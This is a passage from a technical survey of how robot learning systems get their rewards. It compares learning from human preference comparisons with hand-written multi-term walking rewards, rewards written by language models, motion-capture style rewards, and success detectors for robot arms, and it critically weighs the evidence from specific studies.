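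On four simulated tasks, *PEBBLE* usually beat an updated version of the 2017 method. On a four-legged robot, allowing skipped questions and ties led to better policies than requiring an answer to every question. Wrong answers often seriously harmed both methods' performance. The 10% error rate is harsher than the one Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model, because they allowed for random answers, half of which would be right by chance. Asking about clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed worked well on the four-legged robot, although the 2017 study found that a similar rule sometimes hurt performance.

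All these flaws are departures from the formula's answer, and none represents a person who wants something different from what the formula rewards. In such a benchmark, a person who prefers the gentler walk would look like a labeller who makes many mistakes. A script that sums rewards may also poorly imitate people who share the goal that the formula encodes, since Knox and colleagues found that regret fits people's answers better than summed reward does.

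Taranovic and colleagues use a labeller that is closer to regret. They first trained an expert policy for each arm task in the simulator. For each pair of recordings, the expert chose the one whose actions it would have been more likely to take. Each method then learned from 50 or 500 labelled pairs, with no further practice. With 500 pairs, their method averaged 78% success, compared with 74% for the best rival and 57% for simply copying the recordings. With 50 pairs, their method achieved about 51%, and three of the rivals did worse than copying.

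Here the preference labels come from an expert policy instead of directly from a reward, but that expert was trained on a written reward. It succeeded in 95% of attempts on average. An engineer who already had that reward would probably get better results by training on it, although the comparison is uneven because the expert could learn by trial and error and the other policies could not.

The same study also tested the method with ten human labellers, who each answered 50 comparisons for button pressing and 50 for door opening. Each person's answers trained a separate policy. Depending on the version of the method, success was 56% or 57% on the button and 82% or 86% on the door, against 45% and 74% for copying. Ten runs with ten people are much better evidence than the single runs of 2017. Still, both tasks have an obvious outcome, and the researchers graded the policies only by whether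 they achieved it. All the experiments took place in simulation.

### Correcting a written reward with comparisons

Comparisons don't have to replace the formula. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, begin with a rough written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction:

reward = written guess + learned correction

A neural network outputs the correction, which stays between −1 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to the sum of the guess and the correction, so the network has to learn only what the guess gets wrong. For a simulated two-legged walker, the guess was only a penalty for leaning, so the network had to learn everything about moving forward from the comparisons. For arm tasks, the guess was the negative of the total distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal.

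On two arm tasks, policies trained only on an engineer's guess at the reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. With a tenth as many scripted answers, the hybrid still succeeded at least 85% of the time, while *PEBBLE* fell below 60%. The hybrid even learned to press a button from a guess with its sign reversed, because the network learned to associate low values of the guess with preferred behaviour. On another task, however, learning was slower with the reversed guess than with no guess.

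The hybrid also tolerates wrong answers better, as success rates for pressing a button show:

| Source of the reward | Labeller errs mostly on close calls | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete written reward, no comparisons | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparisons alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Engineer's guess plus comparisons | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's guess plus comparisons | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |

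The results in the first column come from a different learning method and a shorter training run than those in the other two, so only figures within the same column are comparable. People judging similar clips could plausibly make errors 15% of the time, and at that rate even the hybrid failed more often than it succeeded.

A bad guess at the reward can do more harm than good. For the walker, GPT-5, a language model, wrote a reward that added points for posture to points for speed. Standing still at the right height earned half of the maximum, and the speed term was almost flat at low speeds, so an untrained robot gained little by starting to walk. The benchmark's own formula multiplies posture by speed, which greatly reduces the reward for standing still. Comparisons first had to correct GPT-5's mistake, and the policy learned more slowly than with the simple penalty for leaning.

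Cao and colleagues also ran their policies on a physical Franka arm. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, the hybrid's policy for picking up a cube and taking it to a goal succeeded in 95% of physical attempts, while *PEBBLE* never succeeded. On a pushing task, the hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts and *PEBBLE* in 90%. A script made all the comparisons using a complete written reward in the simulator. The hardware results therefore show that a rough guess at the reward speeds up learning from comparisons and that the policies transfer, but not that anyone's preferences improved a physical robot. The study also reports no physical attempts by a policy trained directly on the complete reward.

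In a simulated window-opening task, five human volunteers answered 400 comparisons per run. The screen displayed each clip's written return to help with close calls. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. This is direct evidence that people can disagree with a written reward, and it is stronger because the displayed returns should have pushed the volunteers to agree with it. The paper gives no overall rate, so the disagreement could be common or rare. A study of acrobatic quadrotors examined that question directly. The researchers graded the window-opening policies by whether the window opened, so they could not tell whether the volunteers had taught the arm a more graceful movement.

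### Choosing among rewards that a language model wrote

*ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has people choose among complete written rewards. GPT-4 receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes six reward functions. A separate policy trains on each one. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions behind those two videos, with a record of how their terms changed during training, and writes six more. Choosing the best of six takes five comparisons and choosing the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds plus a final choice among the five winners take 49 comparisons.

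Yu and colleagues say that earlier methods needed more than 10,000 comparisons to learn to press a button. At four seconds each, these would take about 11 hours. A hand-engineered reward is also a formula that an engineer can read and edit.

Much of the saving comes from the language model rather than the comparisons. On a simulated robot hand, the method scored 13.2 with 49 scripted comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 0.25 with 15,000. But the best of the language model's rewards scored 9.5 with no feedback. Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model revises its rewards using a measured task score, reached 11.5 on the same hand. If a program can measure success, it can do most of the choosing between rewards without a person.

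When volunteers replaced the script, the average gain over no feedback across five simulated tasks fell from 27% to 18%. The 18% is probably too high. It includes a 55% gain on a quadcopter task, where the change was tiny compared with the variation between runs, and the other four tasks averaged 9%. The volunteers also worked with a newer model, GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores appear to come from the older GPT-4. Each score is the best of five complete experiments, so it reflects what the method can achieve with luck more than what a user should expect.

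*ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the work, describes one task that had no written score, in which volunteers tried to make a simulated humanoid jump like a person. The language model's rewards often produced a robot that raised one leg and pushed off with the other. This would have counted as a jump under a formula that measured only height, because the robot left the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred the result to the best jump obtained without feedback.

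This test checks more directly whether comparisons capture what people want, because the judges had not supplied the feedback and graded without a formula. But they saw only one video from each side, so their votes show which of two jumps they preferred and give little evidence of how reliably the method works. The losing jump came from rewards that the language model never revised. An engineer who watched the one-legged jump could have added a term for using both legs and trained again. The process was also slow despite needing few comparisons, because people had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained.

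The researchers had nine simulated tasks with written scores and left four out of the human trials. Three were so easy that the language model solved them without feedback. In the fourth, a four-legged robot had to follow randomly chosen movement commands, and viewers could not easily tell from the videos whether it did. A simulator can check this by subtracting the robot's velocity from the commanded velocity.

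## What walking, running and flying robots use as reward

Most rewards for robots that walk in the real world mainly measure how closely the robot's velocity matches the commanded velocity. Engineers add a dozen or so smaller terms and train a policy on the sum in simulation.

### One step of a walking reward

*CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep a Lite3, a commercial four-legged robot, walking under loads and on ground that it did not encounter in training. Its method gives the policy an extra signal about unexpected forces on the joints and does not change the reward. The paper trains this method and three rivals with the same reward, a weighted sum of fourteen terms, so that reward is a fair example of ordinary practice.

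The table uses an invented example in which the robot is commanded to walk straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second but is moving at 0.7 and turning slightly. The constant σ sets how fast the first two terms fall as the error grows. Its value here, 0.25, is from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose open-source training code Yang and colleagues built on.

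| Term | Formula | Weight | At this moment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−error²/σ) | 1.0 | error 0.1 m/s | 0.961 |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−error²/σ) | 0.5 | error 0.1 rad/s | 0.480 |
| Vertical velocity | speed² | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.020 |
| Roll and pitch rates | sum of squares | −0.05 | 0.3 and 0.4 rad/s | −0.013 |
| Tilt | (horizontal part of gravity)² | −0.2 | about 6° | −0.002 |
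| Body height | (height − 0.36 m)² | −1.0 | 0.34 m | −0.0004 |
| Torque | sum of squares | −0.00001 | 8 N·m in each of 12 joints | −0.008 |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squares | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² in each joint | −0.030 |
| Action rate | (change in the policy's output)² | −0.01 | 0.2 for each joint | −0.005 |
| Collisions | number of body parts in contact | −1.0 | none | 0 |
| Joint limits | overshoot | −10 | none | 0 |
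| Foot air time | seconds in the air − 0.5, for each landing foot | 1.0 | no foot lands | 0 |
| Standing still | distance from the default pose | −0.05 | command is to walk | 0 |
| Foot slip | speed of feet on the ground | −0.05 | two feet at 0.05 m/s | −0.005 |

The total reward is 1.36, while perfect tracking with no penalties would give 1.5. None of the terms has the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so each can alter the gait.

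Penalties on torque, joint acceleration and action rate together replace the single "jerkiness" term in the simpler formula for a smooth walk. Rudin and colleagues included such penalties to make the motion smoother and more natural. They added the air-time term, which encourages longer steps, because the result looked better. The formula therefore already includes an engineer's aesthetic preference for feet that stay up for half a second.

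The air-time term acts only when a foot lands. A foot that lands after 0.3 seconds in the air scores −0.2, more than twice all the other penalties in the table combined. If each foot lands every 0.6 seconds, or 30 steps, the total penalty for the four feet averages 0.027 per step. The robot could avoid this penalty by never lifting its feet, but dragging all four at 0.7 metres per second would incur a foot-slip penalty of 0.14 per step. Changing one weight can therefore reopen a loophole that another term had closed.

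Standing still would earn the robot about 0.58 at this moment, because it would still get the full reward for not turning. Walking earns about 1.33, including the average penalty for landings. If the engineer multiplied every penalty by eight, standing still would earn more than walking.

### How engineers choose the weights

Engineers find the weights mostly by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a poll in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards that way, and 89% said their final rewards were not the best possible. Rudin and colleagues' simulated robot always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low. They adjusted the weights until these faults were gone, then ran the policy on ANYmal, a four-legged robot used in industrial inspection.

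Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, describe the process in more detail for the Go1, a small four-legged robot made by Unitree. Their reward has nineteen terms, several of which address earlier failures. The robot had scraped its lower legs on the ground when walking backwards, so they penalised lower-leg contact. It had also hit its joint limits for a single step at a time, so they gave the penalty for reaching those limits a weight of −100. They raised the weights on smooth actions and on staying near the default pose because this helped at high speed. The largest positive weight, 10, is on a term that rewards some feet for moving together and others for alternating, which largely determines the gait.

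On hardware, the robot followed commands about as well as under Unitree's own controller and recovered from three kicks of increasing force. Training took about three hours, so an engineer could try several sets of weights in a day.

The width of the tracking curve also needs tuning. *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram four-legged robot, sets σ to 0.005. An error of 0.1 metres per second then removes 86% of the tracking reward, compared with 4% in the table. A narrow curve encourages precise tracking, but it gives an untrained robot almost no credit for improving from a standstill. For Unitree's Go2, *Fast World Planner* (2026) combines wide and narrow curves to encourage precision while still rewarding early progress.

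Much of the tuning was also done years ago, on other robots. Ten of the fourteen weights in the table match those of a reward for Unitree's A1 listed in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which credits the reward to Rudin and colleagues. *Fast World Planner* uses an earlier project's Go2 reward unchanged in simulation and alters only two components before the policy goes onto the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses a new learning algorithm to train seven kinds of simulated legged robot on rewards that engineers had designed for a different algorithm. So engineers who need a reward for ordinary walking can now often edit an existing one instead of writing their own.

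### Why the terms are cheap in a simulator

Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once and finished training in under 20 minutes, after about 147 million simulation steps in total. At every step, the simulator already computes the torques, contact forces and speeds to work out how the robots move next, so adding a reward term takes only one more line of arithmetic.

A policy trained in simulation doesn't need the reward once training ends, so the robot needs no sensors for it. Yang and colleagues rewarded the robot's true velocity during training but left velocity out of the inputs to the policy on the physical robot, because the robot can't measure it directly. A robot that learns outside a simulator has to measure its reward as it learns. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot learning from camera images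 also has to work out its reward from images. That can require a hand-designed vision system or extra instruments around the robot.

### Rewards behind the successes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work that had achieved some success on physical robots and graded each result from 0 (simulation only) to 5 (used in a commercial product). Four-legged walking was the most mature area, and ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported using reinforcement learning to help control their robots. The most mature methods trained in simulation and ran on the robot without further learning.

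The rewards in their account of legged robots include velocity tracking, progress towards waypoints, low energy use and imitation of recorded motion. For two-legged robots, which fall more easily, some researchers rewarded a regular rhythm of footfalls, and others used a conventional controller to generate a gait for the policy to follow. Their account does not include rewards learned from comparisons. Other researchers have trained policies from comparisons and run them on real quadrupeds and quadrotors, but mainly to test the feedback method.

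Flying robots usually have goals that are easier to measure. A quadrotor has to reach a waypoint or hold a position, and a racing drone has to finish the course quickly. Tang and colleagues report that one policy raced drones at the level of human champions. They say reinforcement learning beat model-based control in this task because it could optimise the whole race directly. A written reward can come very close to the real goal for winning a race, but a smooth or dramatic flight for an audience would be harder to specify.

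Hand-written rewards remained standard for walking in 2025 and 2026, although some became much shorter. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) say that humanoid rewards often had more than twenty terms, and they use fewer than ten. Their terms cover velocity, foot height, pose, foot placement, staying upright, staying alive and smooth actions. The penalties start small and grow as the simulated robots learn to stay up for longer, which makes the policy less likely to learn to do nothing early in training. The policy trains in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the researchers ran their policies on the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids.

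Other recent humanoid rewards include terms, mostly about the feet, meant to capture qualities that a viewer might call soft, careful or natural. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) penalises poor foot clearance and large contact forces. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons and feet that come down faster than 1.5 metres per second. *SSR* (2026) puts style in a separate group with a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the main walking terms.

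Removing too many reward terms brings back the problems those terms had solved. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) trained a simulated Go2 with only two terms, velocity tracking and forward progress. The robot learned to vibrate its legs and kept to the commanded speed with irregular footsteps. The comparison policy, trained with a 21-term reward adapted from Unitree's code, walked with a stable gait on the physical robot, although its feet hit the ground rather hard.

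### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do much of the work of writing a reward if that work is mostly editing code and trying it. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote sixteen reward functions, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each. They picked the best policy using a task score supplied with the simulator, such as whether a robot hand had turned an object the right way. They then gave GPT-4 the winning reward and a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote sixteen more reward functions.

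The record matters because a low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward failed. If one term barely changes during training, for instance, the language model can rescale or replace it. Each search ran for five rounds, and five searches per task produced a total of 400 reward functions for that task.

Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka had an advantage because its search used the same score that decided the result, while the experts' entry was a single formula. However, the benchmark's designers had tuned the learning settings to suit the human rewards, which favoured the experts. The result is good evidence that an automated search can improve on a typical published reward, but it doesn't show that engineers would do worse than Eureka if they could also try 400 versions.

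A robot can score highly in simulation by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, and adding a penalty afterwards can teach it to stay still. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore told the language model from the start to include reward terms for stability and smoothness. They then varied the simulator's physical properties, such as friction, one at a time to find the range in which the policy still worked. The language model used those ranges to choose how much to vary each property in a final round of training, so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world.

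On a physical Go1, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies from an existing human-designed set-up. On a robot hand, the best policy turned a cube nearly four times as often in a fixed time as the human-designed one. The researchers then had the Go1 balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier set-up to copy, and it stayed up for minutes at a time indoors and outdoors. Tests on real robots are much better than simulated scores, but the main comparisons changed both the reward and the varied physics, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward. The researchers also had no reliable way to pick the best final policy in simulation and had to try several on the robot.

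Language models still make mistakes, as GPT-5 did in its reward for the two-legged walker, but they greatly reduce the work of writing a reward, which weakens one argument for preference comparisons. The search in Eureka needs a program that can measure success, so it has no score to improve when the goal is a gait that looks relaxed, unless a person judges the results or someone supplies an example.

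### Naturalness from recorded motion

For natural movement, the usual example is a recording of an animal or a person. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd as it paced, trotted, cantered and turned in place. They first converted the dog's movements into joint angles for the A1. A neural network called a discriminator then learned to tell the dog's movements from the robot's. It looks at two successive moments and aims to output *D* = 1 for the dog and *D* = −1 for the robot. The style reward is

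$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

The reward is 1 for a movement that the discriminator classifies as the dog's, 0.75 for one it can't classify (*D* = 0), and 0 for one it confidently classifies as the robot's. The policy trains on 0.65 times this reward plus 0.35 times a hand-written reward for following velocity commands. As the robot's movements improve, the discriminator keeps learning to detect the remaining differences. The method is called an adversarial motion prior because the policy and the discriminator train against each other.

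The discriminator scores short transitions, so the robot does not have to reproduce a recording of the dog from start to finish. It can turn or walk at speeds not in the recording, as long as each small movement resembles the dog's.

In simulation, Escontrela and colleagues compared this reward with a hand-written one with thirteen style terms and with a reward for velocity tracking alone. They measured the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. Lower values mean more efficient walking. Each cell below gives the average speed in metres per second, then the cost of transport.

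| Commanded speed | Motion prior | Written style terms | Velocity tracking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36; 1.07 | 0.41; 1.54 | 0.42; 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77; 0.93 | 0.88; 1.37 | 0.82; 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11; 1.02 | 1.28; 1.40 | 1.22; 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52; 1.12 | 1.67; 1.41 | 1.61; 5.18 |

The policy rewarded only for velocity tracking followed the commands most closely, but it vibrated the robot's legs so violently that the researchers did not risk running it on hardware. The motion prior and the written terms were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.06 metres per second, but the motion prior cut the cost of transport by 21% to 32%. On the physical A1, the policy trained with the motion prior changed from a pace to a canter as the commanded speed rose from one to two metres per second, much as a dog would.

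This supports the idea that a learned style reward can replace a long list of hand-written terms. However, the recording replaced only the style terms, and the engineers still wrote the velocity reward. The hand-written reward used for comparison was only one formula, with a small penalty on torque and none on mechanical power, so a heavier energy term might have narrowed the gap. Tang and colleagues cite work in which minimising energy produced smooth changes of gait on its own. The evidence that the motion was natural consists of footfall patterns, energy use and video, not ratings from people who watched the robot.

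Xing and colleagues later got a less favourable result with an adversarial motion prior on a physical Go2. They trained the prior on movements generated by a conventional controller instead of an animal. The resulting policy walked well in simulation but shuffled its feet on hardware, while a policy trained on a hand-written reward with 21 terms walked stably. They used an off-the-shelf implementation and judged the hardware trials by eye, so the result points to a possible problem with transfer to hardware but doesn't settle how well the method works in general.

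Humanoids that dance or copy a person's movements often use motion tracking, where the reward falls as the robot diverges from the matching moment of a recording. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) lists such a reward for a four-legged robot, with weights of 3.0 for turning velocity, 2.5 for linear velocity, 2.0 for joint angles and 1.5 for the feet. For two humanoids, it adds hand-written penalties for sliding feet, tilted soles and too wide a stance. These corrections are still needed with a recording, probably because the robot's feet and proportions differ from the performer's.

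Seo and colleagues used a short tracking reward from an earlier system, BeyondMimic, to train a G1 to dance, lift a box and push. On the physical robot, one dance lasted more than two minutes. Tracking suits a performance, where the goal is to reproduce a recorded motion. It is more restrictive when the robot has to respond to new commands, because any departure from the recording, even a sensible one, lowers the reward.

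### When no suitable recording exists

Some robots have bodies that no animal shares. The robot in *Around the World* has joints that can turn through full circles, and its reward relies on a written group of "posture and style" terms that penalize slipping feet and straying from a default pose. There is also probably no recording of a dog walking on a yoga ball. Even when a robot has an ordinary body, its owner may want it to move in a way that nobody has performed. For example, the owner may want a four-legged robot that seems cautious around children.

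Xing and colleagues generated example movements using model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of the plan. They added these movements to the policy's training experience until they made up a quarter of it, and left the two-term reward unchanged. The Go2 then learned a regular trot instead of vibrating its legs, and the trot transferred to hardware. When they instead used recordings of the controller bounding, the simulated robot learned to bound.

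The same approach taught a simulated three-legged runner to use all its legs, whereas training on the reward alone had left one leg idle. Setting up a controller took less than half a day per experiment. But someone still has to write down what the controller should minimise, so the engineer's judgement goes into that formula instead of the reward. This works for a trot or a bound, which engineers know how to describe. If the robot should move cautiously around children, choosing between clips may be easier than writing either formula or finding a performer.

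### Why written rewards are so common

Written rewards, with or without recorded motion, have been good enough for commanded walking on many robots. It is much less clear whether preference comparisons would have done better, because researchers seldom tried them. Tang and colleagues note that many papers described only a single physical trial. They also limited their survey to work with some real-world success, so it mostly leaves out the rewards that engineers abandoned. The time spent on tuning is mostly unreported too. Yang and colleagues report four hours of training, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz about three, but neither team says how long it spent choosing reward weights.

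Success on hardware also depends on much besides the reward. When Yang and colleagues dropped their Lite3 robot from a 0.2-metre platform, it landed safely all three times with their method but fell every time with a plain policy trained on the same fourteen reward terms. The results differed because of what each policy could sense.

Researchers probably use hand-written rewards partly because they are convenient. Popular training toolkits include a working reward, and keeping it makes a new algorithm easier to compare with old ones. Learning a reward from human comparisons would require a labelling interface, people to answer and pauses in training. The usual tests measure velocity, falls and recovery from pushes, so they would also miss much of what human comparisons are meant to improve.

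Habit can't be the whole explanation, because motion imitation has spread even though it needs recordings that must be converted to fit the robot's body, and the adversarial version also requires training a second network. Researchers accepted this extra work to get movements they had struggled to describe in a formula. For common movements, using a few seconds of recording to specify style may take less work than collecting hundreds of preference judgments.

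## What robot arms that learn on hardware use as reward

Many robot arms learn on hardware, mostly from camera images, and their rewards tend to be much simpler than those for walking policies trained in simulation. The arm receives a positive reward for finishing the task and either zero or a small fixed penalty at every other step. A walking policy can train on a fourteen-term reward because the simulator provides every quantity in it.

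Suppose an arm has to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. An obvious shaped reward is the negative of the distance between the card and the slot. The joint sensors give the position of the robot's hand, but the card can tilt in the gripper and the motherboard can move, so measuring that distance would require a separate vision system precise enough for a narrow slot.

Distance to the goal would be a poor reward even if the robot could measure it perfectly. A card jammed against the edge of the slot is almost at its goal, but the robot has to lift it away to free it and try again. A distance reward penalises every step of that retreat. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two arms that learned to retreat this way while fitting a panel to a car dashboard. When the pins jammed, the arms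 lifted the panel quickly and brought it down again. In another of the paper's tasks, threading a flexible timing belt over two pulleys, distance to the goal is hard even to define because the belt keeps changing shape.

The researchers used success detectors as the reward and relied on demonstrations and interventions to guide the robot. They avoided shaped rewards because these take a long time to design, work for only one task, and aren't possible for some complex tasks. They don't report testing a shaped reward, so this reasoning is a judgement from experience.

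### Five minutes of images and two hours of practice

HIL-SERL needs a new success detector for each task. An operator steers the arm through the task with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the task is complete, which labels those camera images as successes. The other images count as failures. About 200 success images and 1,000 failure images are usually enough, and collecting them takes roughly ten attempts of ten seconds each, or about five minutes in total. A small network already trained on ordinary photographs then learns to tell the two groups apart. The detectors were between 95% and 99% accurate on test images.

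Even an accurate detector can report false successes in many attempts, because it checks ten images a second. If it misclassified 1% of images of the unfinished task as successes, and the errors were independent, 63% of ten-second attempts would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster in similar images, such as those of a card resting on top of its slot, so the researchers collected extra examples of the kinds of images the detector misclassified.

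The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. It gets a reward of 1 when the detector registers success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and interventions, and the other half from the robot's practice. Short corrections work best, because if the operator often steers the robot all the way to success, the learning algorithm overestimates how promising the robot's situation was before the takeover, and training can become unstable.

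The researchers trained twelve policies this way, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Eleven took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train. The table shows seven of them beside policies that learned by imitation.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with imitation | Time with HIL-SERL (s) | Time with imitation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% | 4.8 | 8.3 |
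| Clipping a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 100% | 95% | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Fitting the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 | 100% | 35% | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 | 100% | 41% | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| Threading a timing belt | 6 | 100% | 2% | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 100% | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 100% | 46% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

For most tasks, the imitation policies had as many demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL, and about as many corrections, but they only copied what the operator did. A person can't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke or a flip, so the imitation policies for those tasks copied 50 demonstrations of the whip stroke and 200 of the flip. Imitation succeeded in 50% of attempts on average across the twelve tasks. When three policies ran in sequence to assemble a whole shelf, HIL-SERL succeeded in ten out of ten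 attempts and imitation in one out of ten.

The reward has no term for speed, but the policies took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. They were faster because discounting makes earlier success worth more. For the memory card, the discount factor γ was 0.97 and the robot took ten steps a second. At the start of an attempt, success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23, while success after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08.

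This sparse reward depended on human demonstrations and corrections. With neither, the robot failed every attempt at the three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel. HIL-SERL thus replaces the engineer's shaping terms with an operator who watches the robot for an hour or two.

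A person scored each Jenga attempt because that task had no success detector. Tasks that involved grasping had a small hand-written penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing. In tasks involving contact, the low-level controller, not the reward, limited how hard the arm could push, whatever the policy commanded. An engineer who can specify a force limit may do better to build it into the controller than to rely on a written or learned reward to teach it.

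These results are strong evidence that practice with an outcome reward can greatly improve on imitation. They don't show how well preference comparisons would have worked, since no policy learned from them. But once a policy succeeds every time, comparisons could improve only its speed, how it does the task, or how much training it needs. The tests were fairly narrow, with starting positions that varied by at most a few centimetres in most tasks and no trials in cluttered or unfamiliar places.

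### When the scene changes

HIL-SERL's detector stays the same after practice begins. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed detector while the scene changed during training. A low-cost arm learned to push candy and to stow a medicine box, in three scenes each, while a person confirmed successes. The detector's agreement with the person eventually fell to about 46% on the first task and 40% on the second. This measure averages the detector's accuracy on confirmed and unconfirmed images, so random guessing would score 50%. A policy that kept practising with such a detector would often be rewarded for failing.

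The fix is to keep training the detector on a person's confirmations. Each confirmed image becomes an example of success, and every other image becomes a provisional example of failure, even if the detector has just rewarded it. Otherwise, a false alarm could become an example of success and make the same false alarm more likely. The drawback is that a real success counts as a failure if the person is slow to confirm it.

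Several safeguards limit sudden changes. An updated detector must score above 92% on images held back from its training, and the program then moves the working detector only a tenth of the way towards it. The robot gets a reward without a person's confirmation only if the detector is more than 95% confident for two images in a row. The detector's agreement with the person fell after each change of scene but recovered, ending at about 96% for pushing candy and 91% for stowing the box. Because the person's confirmations also served as training labels, these figures show that the detector continued to match the person's judgments but don't establish that it was right about success.

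The full system also generates motion differently and trains on old recordings that a program has altered to simulate other lighting. Under changed lighting, it succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing candy and 73% of attempts at stowing the box, compared with 20% and 15% for HIL-SERL. Without the detector updates, the new system's success rates fell to 70% and 47%, so the updates seem to matter a good deal. However, each figure comes from one selected policy, and none of the other methods had the altered recordings.

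*EvoHIL* also includes a written style term, but not in its reward. The policy plans several commands at once, and its training penalises abrupt changes between them. The average change from one command to the next was 44.5% lower on both tasks than with a policy that chose each command separately. Zhang and colleagues caution that this number does not measure how predictable the motion looks to a person.

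Comparing clips would not by itself solve the problem of changing scenes. A reward model trained on clips in one kind of light could fail in another for the same reason a success detector could. Someone would have to keep comparing new clips, just as someone has to keep confirming successes for this detector.

### Learning from attempts at laundry, coffee and boxes

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used success labels for jobs much longer than inserting a memory card, which takes a few seconds. These jobs included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Their robots run a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. The model, developed at the company Physical Intelligence, first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. A method called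 RECAP then improves its performance on a particular task through practice.

A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that label:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The penalty *C* for failure has to be large, or the robot would get the best return by failing quickly, as the walking robot did by falling at once. At fifty steps a second, folding a shirt in 60 seconds gives a return of about −3,000. If *C* were only 1,000, dropping the shirt after 20 seconds would give a higher return, about −2,000.

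One label for several thousand steps does not show which movements helped. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict the rest of the return from the current camera images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, this amounts to predicting how many steps remain. The program can then calculate the advantage of what the robot did over the next 50 steps:

advantage = reward over 50 steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

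Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles a sleeve and the prediction rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. The advantage has the same form as the regret model of human judgement, except that regret is measured against the best possible future, while this value function predicts what the demonstrators and earlier policies would typically achieve. In effect, the value function uses success labels to learn the step-by-step guidance that an engineer would otherwise write as shaping terms.

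The policy uses the advantage through advantage conditioning. The program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The threshold usually marks about 40% of newly collected data as positive, and operators' corrections always count as positive. The model learns to reproduce every action given its label. When the robot later works on its own, the program always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

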